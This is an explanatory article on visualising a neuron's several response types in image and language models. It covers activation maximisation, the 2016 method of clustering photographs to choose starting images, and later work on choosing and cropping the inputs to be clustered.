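# Separating a neuron's response types by clustering before visualising each one

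## What a neuron's facets are and why one synthetic image can hide them

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's output. Each number is the output of one neuron, or unit, and is called that neuron's activation on the input. Image models often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image. One filter's outputs make up a channel, and researchers use "neuron" both for a channel at one position and for the channel over all positions. Interpretability is the study of what trained networks compute internally, and much of it involves finding which inputs strongly activate each neuron.

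A neuron's facets are the distinct types of input to which it responds strongly, and many neurons have several. A neuron that detects bell peppers has to respond to red and green ones, whole and cut. Another neuron, in a different network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A common way to visualise a neuron is to synthesise a single image that activates it as strongly as possible, but it is hard to show several facets in one image. A family of methods therefore sorts inputs into groups first and then makes one image per group.

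### Activation maximisation

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximisation, the technique behind these portraits. Unlike training, it keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image. It starts from random noise and computes the gradient of the neuron's activation, which shows how the activation would change with a small change in each pixel. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats until the activation stops rising by much. The image at which a run settles is called an optimum.

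Erhan and colleagues kept the image within bounds by rescaling it after each step to the average magnitude of the images in their dataset. Later work mostly subtracts a penalty, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the objective as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a regularisation penalty, a number that grows as the image departs from what photographs look like. Without the penalty the search tends to end in fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly and looks like nothing to a person. One common choice of $R$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that speckle costs more than smooth colour. Each step then follows both gradients, with $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ setting how much weight each one gets:

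$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

A synthetic image can show more clearly than a photograph which features a neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. In a synthetic image, the optimisation produced every feature because it raised the objective.

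### What a single optimum leaves out

The standard examples of this problem come from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which used GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. For one neuron in a middle layer (unit 143 of mixed4a), plain activation maximisation gave an image with two eyes and edges that all curved downward. From that image alone, the neuron appears to detect the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and his co-authors then generated several images together, adding a term to the objective that pushed them to differ. Some had no eyes and one had edges curving upward, but all had fur texture. The photographs that activate the neuron also suggest that it responds to fur texture, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

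A neuron in a later layer (unit 55 of mixed4e) gave a stranger result. The varied images showed cats, foxes and cars, so no single idea described them all, unlike in the fur case, where the single optimum had led to too narrow a description of one idea.

A synthetic image can also fail by mixing facets. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) suggests that this happens for a neuron that detects bell peppers because the objective doesn't specify which sort of pepper to draw, so different areas of the image may show fragments of different sorts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. Channel 1660 responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers, and its synthetic image contains cauliflower patterns and pieces of clock.

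Such a mixture can arise even when the search works correctly. Suppose a neuron adds the activations of two units in the layer below, one of which reaches 5 on a cat's face while the other reaches 4 on a car. An image of a cat alone gives 5 and an image of a car alone gives 4, but an image containing both gives 9, so gradient ascent favours the combined image. That image activates the neuron most, but it is a poor guide to what activates the neuron in practice, since few photographs contain both a cat and a car.

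### Why repeating the search is not enough

An obvious way to look for a neuron's other facets is to run the optimisation many times from different random images. Erhan and colleagues tried this early on, with nine random starts per neuron, on third-layer neurons in two kinds of network. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern and reached similar activations. They found this surprising because a third-layer neuron's activation is a complicated function of the input and could easily have had many separate peaks.

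However, the 2009 experiments used tiny images, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or natural-scene patches of 12 by 12 pixels. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer converged on a single optimum. The 2009 result alone is therefore weak evidence for claims about large image classifiers.

Better evidence comes from the 2016 experiments of Nguyen and colleagues on an ImageNet network. When they optimised images for one hidden neuron from very different starting pictures, such as a white photocopier and a truck, the runs ended at the same concept, a yellow dog. When they started the bell-pepper neuron from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper, the optimisation produced a whole pepper. One of their explanations is that whole peppers may be so much more common in the training images that far more starting points lead to them. Another is that the network may never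 have learned to connect stuffing with peppers, in which case the neuron has no stuffed-pepper facet to find.

Random starts produce some variety. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, used the differences among such images to learn which changes a neuron tolerates. But Nguyen and colleagues report in their 2019 survey that different random starts often converge to similar results, so ten matching images are weak evidence that a neuron has only one facet. To get more variety, researchers have started each run from the average of a cluster of photographs or, as Olah and his co-authors did, optimised a batch of images to differ from one another.

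### Multifaceted and polysemantic neurons

A bell-pepper neuron and a cat-and-car neuron both have several facets, but the literature uses different terms for them. A multifaceted neuron responds to varied forms of one concept. For example, the "grocery store" neuron in the 2016 study has to respond to rows of produce, a cashier at work and a shopfront seen from the car park. A polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated concepts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to unit 55 of mixed4e as their example in *Zoom In*. They argue that it does not respond to some subtle quality that cats and cars share, because its synthetic images contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things.

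The 2017 list of the neuron's facets was cats, foxes and cars, while the 2020 list was cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The network had not changed, but people decide how finely to divide a neuron's responses, and they do not always divide them the same way.

The boundary between multifaceted and polysemantic neurons is also unclear, because a sufficiently general word can make a polysemantic neuron count as multifaceted. The appendix of *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, contrasts a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons with one that responds to dice and poetry, but notes that "shared meaning" is for now a subjective test. Many cases are less clear than these two. One neuron in the 2016 study looked at first like a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver, but the photographs that activated it most strongly also included whales and sharks,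 so perhaps it detects "something underwater". Similarly, *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "airplane" and "airport", which are two concepts, or one if "aviation" counts.

Attempts to measure the difference suggest that it is a matter of degree, with no natural cutoff. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) took the 100 photographs that most activate each neuron in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, cropped them to the relevant part, and split them into two groups by visual similarity. They compared the average distance between the groups with the average distance inside them. The split made the groups somewhat more uniform for most of the 2,048 neurons, and considerably more uniform for a few hundred.

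Deciding whether a channel is polysemantic therefore requires choosing a threshold. Hesse and colleagues call a channel polysemantic if two classes of image activate it through sufficiently different units in the previous layer, meaning that their similarity score is below 0.5. They chose that figure by hand, after checking that almost all the pairs of classes below it were unrelated in meaning. Their leading example, the clock-and-cauliflower channel, scores 0.47, so a threshold of 0.45 would have excluded it.

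### Three meanings of "several facets"

The claim that a neuron has three facets is ambiguous, because it may refer to the neuron's natural inputs, the peaks of its response, or the connections that feed into it.

Groups among the natural inputs are the easiest to look for. The researcher collects the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly (its top-activating set), measures how similar they are, and checks whether they form clusters. This works for text as well as images. *NeuronScope* (2026) plots the pieces of text that activate one neuron in the fifth layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and they form several well-separated clusters. The groups found this way depend on the measure of similarity and on the dataset, which may lack examples of a facet.

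Separate local maxima are peaks in the objective $a(x) - R(x)$. At each peak, any small change to the image lowers the score, and a run of activation maximisation should end at one of them. This definition depends on the penalty, since changing $R$ can move or remove a peak, but not on any dataset.

A neuron's facets can have separate upstream causes, meaning that different units in the previous layer activate the neuron. Before any final non-linear step, a neuron in a simple layer computes a weighted sum $\sum_j w_j q_j + b$, where $q_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the previous layer, $w_j$ is the weight connecting it to the neuron, and $b$ is a constant. Each product $w_j q_j$ is that unit's exact contribution to the sum on a given input, and these products form the contribution vector. If cats activate the neuron through one set of units and cars through another, their contribution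 vectors point in different directions. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits neurons using a method that assumes distinct concepts use different upstream units.

These counts can disagree. Stuffed peppers form a group among the photographs, but a run that starts from one of them may end at a whole pepper. Yosinski and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in a neuron that responded to both dogs' faces and flowers. Its nine strongest photographs all showed dogs' faces, while the synthetic images partly showed flowers.

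Images that look different can activate a neuron through similar contributions from the previous layer. Dreyer and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 neuron, number 271, that responds to toy windmills and to dogs' ears. CLIP, a separate model they used to judge visual similarity, puts the windmills and the dogs in different groups. Grouping the images by the previous layer's contributions does not separate them, probably because the neuron detects triangular shapes.

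A neuron with separate upstream causes can still respond to a single concept. In the network that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied, one chain of neurons detects dogs' heads facing left and a mirrored chain detects heads facing right, and the two meet in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Separate upstream causes are a reason to suspect polysemanticity, but ordinary multifaceted neurons can have them too.

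The toy neuron that adds its cat and car inputs shows the remaining mismatch. It has two upstream causes and, if no photograph shows a cat beside a car, two groups of natural inputs, but it may have only one peak, at an image containing both.

A causal definition is stricter than any of the three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a neuron in a language model as polysemantic only if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and interventions on those activations change the model's behaviour for both. Finding two distinct clusters therefore doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic in this sense without an experiment on the network.

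### The tools for sorting

Sorting inputs by computer requires a list of numbers for each one, such as the activations it produces in some layer or its contribution vector. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, often thousands in total. This work repeatedly uses four standard tools for handling such points.

K-means sorts the points into $k$ groups, where the user chooses $k$. It places $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns $k$ groups even when the data has no natural groups.

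Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points spread out most and keeps only their positions along those directions. It can reduce thousands of dimensions to a few dozen while preserving as much of the overall spread as any linear projection to that many dimensions can.

t-SNE draws a map of the points, usually in two dimensions, and tries to keep each point near the ones that were its close neighbours in the original space. It sacrifices long distances to do so, and the size of a clump on the map, or the width of the gap between two clumps, may mean very little.

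UMAP makes maps for the same purpose. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, then lays out the resulting network in a few dimensions. It is usually faster than t-SNE on large collections, but interpreting the gaps and clump sizes in its maps requires the same caution.

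## The original method of starting one optimisation per cluster

Random starting images usually lead activation maximisation to the same optimum, so researchers began using clusters of photographs to direct each run towards a different facet. The first two studies to do this, in 2015 and 2016, both used AlexNet-type image classifiers. AlexNet, a 2012 design that later networks have surpassed, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers (fc6, fc7 and fc8), in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. fc6 and fc7 contain 4,096 units each, and fc8 contains one output neuron for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

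### Restricting the network to one cluster's units

In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) wanted to show the different styles of object that a classifier accepts as one class, such as pool tables that look very different. Existing synthetic images mixed the styles together. Wei and colleagues attributed this to the optimisation using every connection in the fully connected layers at once, so their method limits the optimisation to the connections that one style uses.

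The method relies on a simple property of the units in these layers. Each unit passes its value on if the value is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so any given photograph leaves some units on and others off. A list of ones and zeros recording which units are on is called a mask. When the optimisation works out how to change the image, the gradient passes back through the masks:

$$\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial x} = W_8^{t}\, m_7\, W_7^{\top}\, m_6\, W_6^{\top}\, m_5\, \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}$$

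Here $a_t$ is the activation of the output neuron for class $t$, and $W_8^t$ holds that neuron's incoming weights. $W_7$ and $W_6$ are the weights into fc7 and fc6, $m_7$, $m_6$ and $m_5$ are the masks, and $\Phi$ is the output of the last convolutional layer. A unit with a zero in its mask passes no gradient back, so it does not affect how the image changes. In ordinary activation maximisation the current image determines the masks, but Wei and colleagues set some of them in advance.

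To separate the styles of a class, they clustered the fc7 activations of its photographs into groups they called topics. For each topic, they imposed its mask as $m_7$ and then maximised the class neuron as usual. The resulting images differed in scale, viewing angle, colour, state and content.

Layer fc7 suits this clustering because researchers had already used it to find similar images, and because each output neuron computes a weighted sum of fc7 activations. If the network gives two photographs with fc7 activations $f_1$ and $f_2$ the same top class, then every blend $(1-\alpha) f_1 + \alpha f_2$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, also has that top class. Each class therefore occupies one connected region of fc7 space with no gaps. Its styles can only be dense areas within that region, so the borders between them are partly a matter of choice.

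Wei and colleagues also tried other masks. When they let the gradient through at only some positions of the last convolutional layer, the images for the "terrier" neuron showed much the same dog's head at every position. The images for the "monastery" neuron showed different parts of a building at different heights, with domes at the top, then windows, then doors. They also switched off a random half of the units in fc6 and fc7, as in dropout, a common training technique. Different random masks gave different poses, species and scales, and changing the mask had more effect than changing the random starting image. This weakens the evidence from the topic masks, because if arbitrary masks also produce distinct styles, a distinct image for each topic doesn't prove that the topic is a real facet.

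Later authors describe this work in two incompatible ways, each partly right. Nguyen and colleagues, in the 2016 study, credit it as the first method to visualise separate facets and describe it as masking the pathways that carry the gradient, but they omit the clustering that chose the topic masks. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and his co-authors write that Wei's group clustered the activations and went on "optimizing for the cluster centroids". This suggests that the image was pushed towards a cluster's average activations, but in Wei's paper the objective was still the class neuron's activation.

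The closest match to the centroid account is a demonstration in *mNeuron*, visualisation software by Wei, Zhou and colleagues. It clusters the fully connected responses to a class's photographs, picks the most active neurons in each pattern, and optimises an image to maximise their summed activation. The image represents a group of hidden neurons, so it isn't strictly a facet of any one neuron.

Nguyen and colleagues also objected that the 2015 method had shown only two facets per output neuron and could not find all of them systematically. The main examples do come in pairs, but the clustering is not limited to two facets, and Wei and colleagues used three styles of angora cat in an image-editing demonstration.

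### The 2016 procedure

Nguyen and colleagues left the network unrestricted and used each cluster to choose a starting image. They called the result multifaceted feature visualization and tested it on CaffeNet, a slight variant of AlexNet. CaffeNet leaves the correct class out of its top five guesses on 20.1% of images, against 18.2% for AlexNet. For an output neuron, the procedure begins with all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that neuron's class:

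1. Run each photograph through the network and record its fc7 activations, a code of 4,096 numbers.
2. Reduce each code to 50 numbers with PCA.
3. Place all the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE.
4. Divide the map into ten groups with k-means.
5. In each group, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation from that average image.

If $N_c$ is the set of 15 photographs nearest the centre of cluster $c$, the starting image is

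$$x_0^{(c)} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i \in N_c} x_i$$

All ten runs then maximise the same objective, $a(x) - R(x)$, which contains no information about the cluster. Once a run has started, nothing pulls the image back if it drifts towards another facet, whereas Wei's masks act at every step.

In the last step, Nguyen and colleagues alternated between changing the image to raise the activation and replacing it with a nearby image whose neighbouring pixels differ less, whereas the textbook version subtracts a smoothness penalty from the activation. They also optimised a random 227 by 227 pixel crop of a 272 by 272 canvas at each iteration, so a pattern had to activate the neuron in slightly different positions to remain in the image.

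Nguyen and colleagues chose 15 photographs because the results looked better than with 1, 50, 100 or 200. They also set the number of clusters by hand. With k-means set to ten, every class gets ten groups, however many facets its neuron has. They described finding the true number automatically as an important open question, and some later methods infer it from the data. Bağcı and colleagues, for example, use a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups. K-means also runs on the t-SNE map, where the distances between clumps are unreliable, so it may split a natural group or merge two.

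### The bell pepper and grocery store neurons

The procedure gave its most orderly results on the bell-pepper neuron. The neuron's ten clusters include a single red pepper on a white background, groups of red peppers, and yellow peppers. Three more contain green peppers that differ mainly in their setting: on the plant, on a cutting board, and against a dark background. Most of the synthetic images match their clusters, each showing one kind of pepper in fairly natural colours. A single optimisation had combined several kinds in one image.

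As the three green clusters show, the method's facets are types of photograph, because the fc7 code describes the whole photograph, including the background. For a neuron that responded only to the pepper, the method could still produce three green-pepper images, each with the background from its starting image.

The facets of the "grocery store" neuron vary much more than those of the pepper neuron, since a row of oranges and a shopfront seen from the car park have no object in common. The synthetic images showed these scenes separately. The network gave some of the images a different label, even though they had been optimised to activate the grocery-store neuron. It classified one as "custard apple" and another as "fig", with "grocery store" second in both cases.

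Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the training photographs, many of which show rows of fruit or vegetables that have ImageNet classes of their own. They expected that "grocery store" would have been the top label without regularisation. The smoothing and the starting image together kept the optimisation near a picture of fruit that also strongly activates another neuron. So an image made for one neuron can be a better example of what another detects, and a viewer can't tell this from the image alone.

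Other output neurons had equally varied facets. The method produced interiors with rows of seats and a stage for "movie theater", as well as façades by day and by night. It produced a tie on a white background, one person wearing a tie, two people wearing ties, and cats in bow ties for "bow tie". The images for "fishing reel" included close-ups of reels, reels lying beside fish, and people fishing at sea. Nguyen and colleagues selected many of these examples by hand to illustrate the variety.

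### Why an average photograph helps

The average of 15 photographs is blurry but keeps the colours and rough layout of its group. Earlier synthetic images tended to have similar unnatural backgrounds regardless of class. When optimisation started from these averages, underwater scenes looked underwater and outdoor scenes had blue skies.

The effect is clearest for the "milk can" neuron. The 2016 paper also introduced centre-biased regularisation, which draws a blurry object under heavy smoothing and then sharpens it, giving the central pixels more optimisation steps than the edges. Used alone, this technique produced a single milk can with no surroundings. When the run started from an average of milk-can photographs, which contained a blurry brown surface, it produced a milk can on a table. Adding centre bias to the clustering method made little difference, perhaps because most ImageNet photographs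 already have their subject in the middle.

Nguyen and colleagues considered two explanations for why average images work. One is that the blurred colours start the search near realistic pictures, and the optimisation fills in suitable details. The other is that the average contains a faint copy of each original photograph, and the optimisation recovers one or more of them.

To test what happens between facets, they chose two random photographs from different clusters of the ostrich class and made eight intermediate images that changed gradually from one photograph to the other. They then ran activation maximisation from each intermediate image. The results showed either large ostrich heads against a blue sky or distant ostriches on a grassy plain, with no mixture of the two.

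The results fit the colour-and-layout explanation better than the faint-copy one, though Nguyen and colleagues did not consider the evidence conclusive. A blend of two photographs resolves into one of them, which seems to favour the faint-copy explanation, but the runs did not reproduce the photographs themselves. Even a run that began from a single unblended photograph kept only its general type and redrew the rest, adding extra ostriches. Runs that began from averages of 15 photographs often ignored the strongest outlines in the average, and the cheeseburger and the milk can both came out smaller than the blur suggested.

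The blending experiment also gave a result that neither explanation accounts for. In the fishing-reel class, the starting images ranged from a fisherman against water and sky to a fish on grass. The two nearest the fisherman end should have been the easiest cases, but they produced a close-up of a reel. The fisherman scene appeared only at the third image, and Nguyen and colleagues could not explain why. At the fish end, the optimisation added more fish and no reels, so fish alone can activate the reel neuron.

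Earlier work had suggested that classifiers learn only a few local features of each class, such as a texture, and ignore the overall structure. Nguyen and colleagues argued that their coherent scenes showed the opposite. The images support this to some extent, because the optimisation redrew the objects and supplied details that the starting blur lacked. But part of the structure came from the photographs, and the images alone don't show how much.

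### Facets in hidden layers

Neurons in the hidden layers have no associated class to take photographs from, so Nguyen and colleagues collected the 1,000 images that activated each neuron most strongly from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For convolutional neurons, which see only part of the image, they used patches. They computed the codes in the neuron's own layer. In the third convolutional layer, for example, the code for a position is the list of all 384 channel activations there. They also tried smaller collections, down to 0.05% of the validation set, and saw no improvement.

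In the first two layers, the images for different clusters looked much the same. At the third layer they began to differ slightly in rotation, pose and colour. In later layers they also differed in the number of objects, and then in the kind of scene, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face compared with two ostriches in the distance. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that neurons in later layers are more multifaceted, and related this to the known tendency of those layers to respond the same way despite larger changes in the input.

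The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Nguyen and colleagues picked the example neurons by hand and judged the differences by looking at four images for each. Neurons in early layers also respond to only a small patch of the image, which limits how much their visualisations can visibly vary. Nguyen and colleagues also write in the introduction that neurons at all levels are multifaceted, which doesn't fit their results for the first two layers.

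Gupta and Kumar (2025) later found a similar pattern in a different network, ResNet-50. Their paper, *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, scored channels by how well their strongest patches split into distinct, nameable clusters. Channels in the last block of layers scored higher than those in the block before it. One of the three parts of the score compares the clusters with randomly rotated copies of the same data. Rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so this comparison can't detect clusters that arose by chance. The study also covers only these two late blocks of one network, so it provides no evidence about the early layers.

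### Runs that left their cluster

The method fails when an optimisation run moves away from its starting facet. This happened in three kinds of cases, each with a different set of possible causes.

The bell-pepper neuron shows the mildest failure. One of its ten clusters contains stuffed peppers, but the synthetic image for that cluster does not show one. Optimisations started from single photographs of stuffed peppers also produced whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that this may be because stuffed peppers are rare, because the network never learned about stuffing, or because stuffed and whole peppers share so many features, such as colour and shiny skin, that the starting image pushes the optimisation too weakly towards the stuffed kind.

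An experiment from later that year bears on the frequency explanation. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced average photographs with a second network trained to generate realistic images, and searched for the input to that network whose image most activates the neuron. For some classes, the results never showed the typical whole object. The researchers report in the supplementary materials that photographs of the whole object were rare in these classes, at 2% of the school-bus class and 3% of the tabby-cat class. They moved those photographs into new classes and trained a network on the enlarged set of classes. The images for the new classes' neurons then showed whole school buses with wheels and windows, and cats in a standing pose.

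The experiment shows that a type of image can be missing from a neuron's visualisation because it is rare in the class, even though the network can learn it. That makes the frequency explanation for stuffed peppers more likely but doesn't rule out other explanations, since a neuron trained on few stuffed peppers may also give stuffing little weight.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the clustering for the ostrich output neuron, using validation images chosen by how strongly they activated it. Some clusters contained leopards, lizards or other birds, and one consisted mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. Optimisation runs that started from the averages of these clusters still produced images of ostriches.

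The choice of photographs is part of the problem. The validation set contains only about 50 images of each class, so if Nguyen and colleagues used 1,000 images per neuron, as they did in the hidden layers, about 950 showed something other than an ostrich. These clusters may therefore reflect weak responses that only a large collection would include. However, the nine strongest images for an output neuron usually included at least one from another class, so not all such responses are weak. The ostrich image correctly shows what activates the neuron most, but it does not show that the neuron also responds to lizards.

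Convergence was strongest in fc6 and fc7. The neuron that kept producing a yellow dog was in fc6, and its image was actually a hybrid of a dog and a bathtub. Unit 22 of fc6, whose image looks like a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver, also responds to bells, human faces and trucks. Its runs that started from averages of faces and of cars all ended at nearly the same picture, something like a turtle wearing goggles. Some fc7 neurons also converged on one image, but a more coherent one, such as an arch or a quail-like bird.

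Nguyen and colleagues proposed several explanations for unit 22. Impure clusters might be partly responsible, in which case more clusters or a different objective could separate the turtles from the divers. They can't be the only cause, because clusters as different as faces and cars led to the same image. The neuron might also truly respond to several concepts, because the output layer uses it to recognise many classes. A related possibility is that it belongs to a distributed code, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern over many neurons and no single neuron has a clear meaning.

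The remaining explanation is that the photographs share a simple visual feature. Most contain a roughly circular outline, of varying size, that looks a little like goggles. If the neuron detects that outline, the faces, bells and turtles all belong to one facet, and the runs should converge.

To choose between these explanations, Nguyen and colleagues used two methods that trace a neuron's activation back to individual pixels. Deconvolution gave results too noisy to interpret. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the activation among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the image, highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, and also of a metal bell, people's heads and car wheels. A goggle detector would produce this result, but so might a neuron that responds to several kinds of object. Nguyen and colleagues reported no test with plain circles, which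 could have distinguished the two, and concluded that they did not know what the neuron detects.

They tried to stop runs from drifting by penalising movement away from the average image's activations in a high layer such as fc7, but this did not improve the results in preliminary experiments. *The Mind's Eye* (2021) later returned to the idea, adding a term to the objective that pulls the image towards a set of target activations for its cluster.

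### Judging the images by eye

All of the 2016 results depend on people looking at images. Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on classes that the earlier papers had already illustrated, which reduced the risk of choosing favourable examples. They described the comparison as subjective and showed in it only the image from the largest of the ten clusters. They noted that this cluster might contain the most typical photographs or might be a remainder that k-means had failed to divide. They did not count how many of the ten runs per neuron stayed with their facet, so the failure rate is unknown.

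The generator study faced the same difficulty, noting that there is no rigorous way to measure how interpretable an image is. It also found no correlation between how strongly a synthetic image activates its neuron and how recognisable the image looks, so the activation can't replace human judgement.

The generator study provides a partial check on the 2016 images. On the same CaffeNet, images from the two methods often suggested that a hidden neuron detects the same thing, although the generator did not start from photographs and handled animal faces badly. The generator images also showed mixed objects in layers fc6 and fc7, both in CaffeNet and in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The mixtures are therefore unlikely to come from averaging photographs or from something peculiar to ImageNet classes.

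The generator produced more realistic pictures, but it did less to reveal a neuron's facets. *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, a follow-up from late 2016, reports that the generator's samples lacked diversity and often converged on the same result from different random starts. The supplement to the generator study suggested activating two neurons together as a remedy. Combining "prison" with "candles" gave an outdoor view of a prison at night, and combining "American lobster" with "candles" gave people eating lobster from a plate. This can reveal a facet that no single run had shown, but the researcher has to guess which second neuron will bring it out.

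The cluster-based method won two best-paper awards at a visualisation workshop in 2016, but *Feature Visualization* later credited it with limited success. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues said the same of the whole family of techniques for producing varied images, including their own, and pointed out that each technique adds settings to choose.

The code that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune released includes ten average images for each of the "bell pepper" and "movie theater" neurons, but not the program that computes them. Anyone applying the method to another neuron has to reimplement the clustering from the paper's description.

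## Choosing which natural inputs to cluster and how to measure their similarity

The 2016 clustering depended on which photographs were sorted and which numbers were used to compare them. The choice of photographs probably gave the ostrich neuron its clusters of leopards and giraffes. Comparing photographs by their fc7 codes gave the bell-pepper neuron three clusters of green peppers. Later methods made both choices differently.

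### How many inputs, and how strongly activating

A top-activating set that is too small can miss a facet. Suppose dogs raise a neuron's activation to about 10 and mazes raise it to about 6. If the dataset has several hundred photographs of dogs, the top 100 images will all show dogs, and no clustering method can find the mazes. A large enough set includes the mazes, but it also includes images that barely activate the neuron and may have nothing in common.

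Researchers have not agreed on how many images to cluster per neuron. Dreyer and colleagues used 100, while Nguyen and colleagues had collected 1,000 for each hidden neuron. Bağcı and colleagues point out that a larger set covers a wider range of activation strengths and may therefore capture more concepts.

Another option is to spread the same number of inputs over a wider range of activations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) does this for neurons in language models. It ranks excerpts of web text, each 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), by the neuron's average activation. It then takes 1,000 excerpts at even intervals through the top 1%, instead of the 1,000 strongest. In a corpus of ten million excerpts, the top 1% would contain 100,000, so this percentile sampling would keep every hundredth one.

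PRISM then uses a separate sentence-embedding model to convert each excerpt into a list of numbers, and sorts the excerpts into five groups with k-means. A large language model describes each group from its 20 strongest excerpts. To check a description, Kopf and colleagues generate ten new texts that contain the described concept and compare the neuron's activation on them with its activation on 1,000 unrelated texts. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen concept text activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so a useless description should score about 0.5.

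They used this score to compare excerpts from different quarters of the activation distribution in GPT-2 XL, reporting the best of the five descriptions for each neuron. Excerpts from the top quarter averaged 0.85, the same as excerpts from the top 1%. The two middle quarters averaged 0.74 and the lowest quarter 0.69, barely above the 0.68 that the method scored when Kopf and colleagues gave it random sentences in random groups. Even random input scores well above 0.5 because the best of five poor descriptions will often fit a little by luck.

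These results suggest that sampling can extend well below the highest activations without making the best description worse. They don't show that the lower levels contain no facets. A description scores well when it describes inputs that activate the neuron more than ordinary text does, so an accurate description of a facet in the middle of the range would score poorly.

### Evidence that concepts occupy different activation ranges

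Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied activations below a neuron's highest ones. They took labelled texts, such as news stories marked World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech, and plotted each neuron's activations separately for each label. Each label's activations formed roughly a bell curve. In the neurons that responded most strongly, the curves for different labels had different centres and overlapped only partly.

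Neuron 1525 of Llama-3.2-3B is one example. Stories near the centre of its Sci/Tech curve are about microprocessors. Stories towards the upper end mix technology with business, such as one about subscription plans for wireless internet. Those towards the lower end include ones about marathon runners and voting by soldiers overseas. A researcher who read only the texts that activate the neuron most strongly would see technology companies and their prices and could miss the microprocessors.

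Haider and colleagues also tested whether the ranges matter to the model's behaviour. For each label and neuron they computed the mean activation $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and defined the label's range as

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

This covers almost 99% of a bell curve. They then set a neuron's activation to zero only when it fell within the target label's range, and compared this with setting it to zero on every input. In both cases they zeroed many neurons at once, half of those in the chosen layer of GPT-2 and 30% in Llama.

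In GPT-2, on news stories, the two interventions reduced accuracy on the target label about equally, by 85 percentage points with ranges and 87 without. Accuracy on the other labels fell by 6 points with ranges and 16 without. In Llama, accuracy on the other labels fell by 48 points with ranges and 66 without. If each label had its own range, zeroing one range should have barely affected the other labels. That was nearly true in GPT-2, but in Llama the ranges must overlap a great deal. One possible reason for the difference is that Haider and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2, but not Llama, to classify these texts, which would tend to push the labels apart in GPT-2's late layers.

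In GPT-2's early layers, the curves for different labels overlap substantially, and they become distinct only from about the fifth or sixth layer. Neurons that respond weakly to a label show the most overlap.

However, a label does not necessarily correspond to a separate facet. A neuron that responds more strongly to more technical vocabulary would have different average activations for sports, business and technology texts, although it responds to only one thing. The bell curves therefore justify sampling below the peak, but each curve could be part of one graded response. Recording every input's activation alongside its cluster helps show whether two groups differ in kind or mainly in strength.

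### Cropping to the part that activates the neuron

Clustering whole photographs can group them by content that has nothing to do with the neuron's response, which usually makes up much of a photograph. The patches that Nguyen and colleagues used avoid much of this problem when a neuron's receptive field is small. In the late layers of modern networks, however, the receptive field can cover most or all of the image, so the researcher has to find out which part caused the response.

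Dreyer and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the neuron's activation back to the pixels. They smoothed the resulting map slightly, scaled it so that its highest value was 1, and cropped the photograph to the area containing all values above 0.01. They also darkened the irrelevant parts of each crop for their figures, but not when passing the crops to another model for comparison, because that model might not have been trained on images with dark masks.

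Another option is to collect individual positions instead of whole images, as Bağcı and colleagues do. A position is a location in a convolutional layer or a token in a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches). One photograph can then appear several times in a top-activating set, for example once for a dog and once for the violin beside it.

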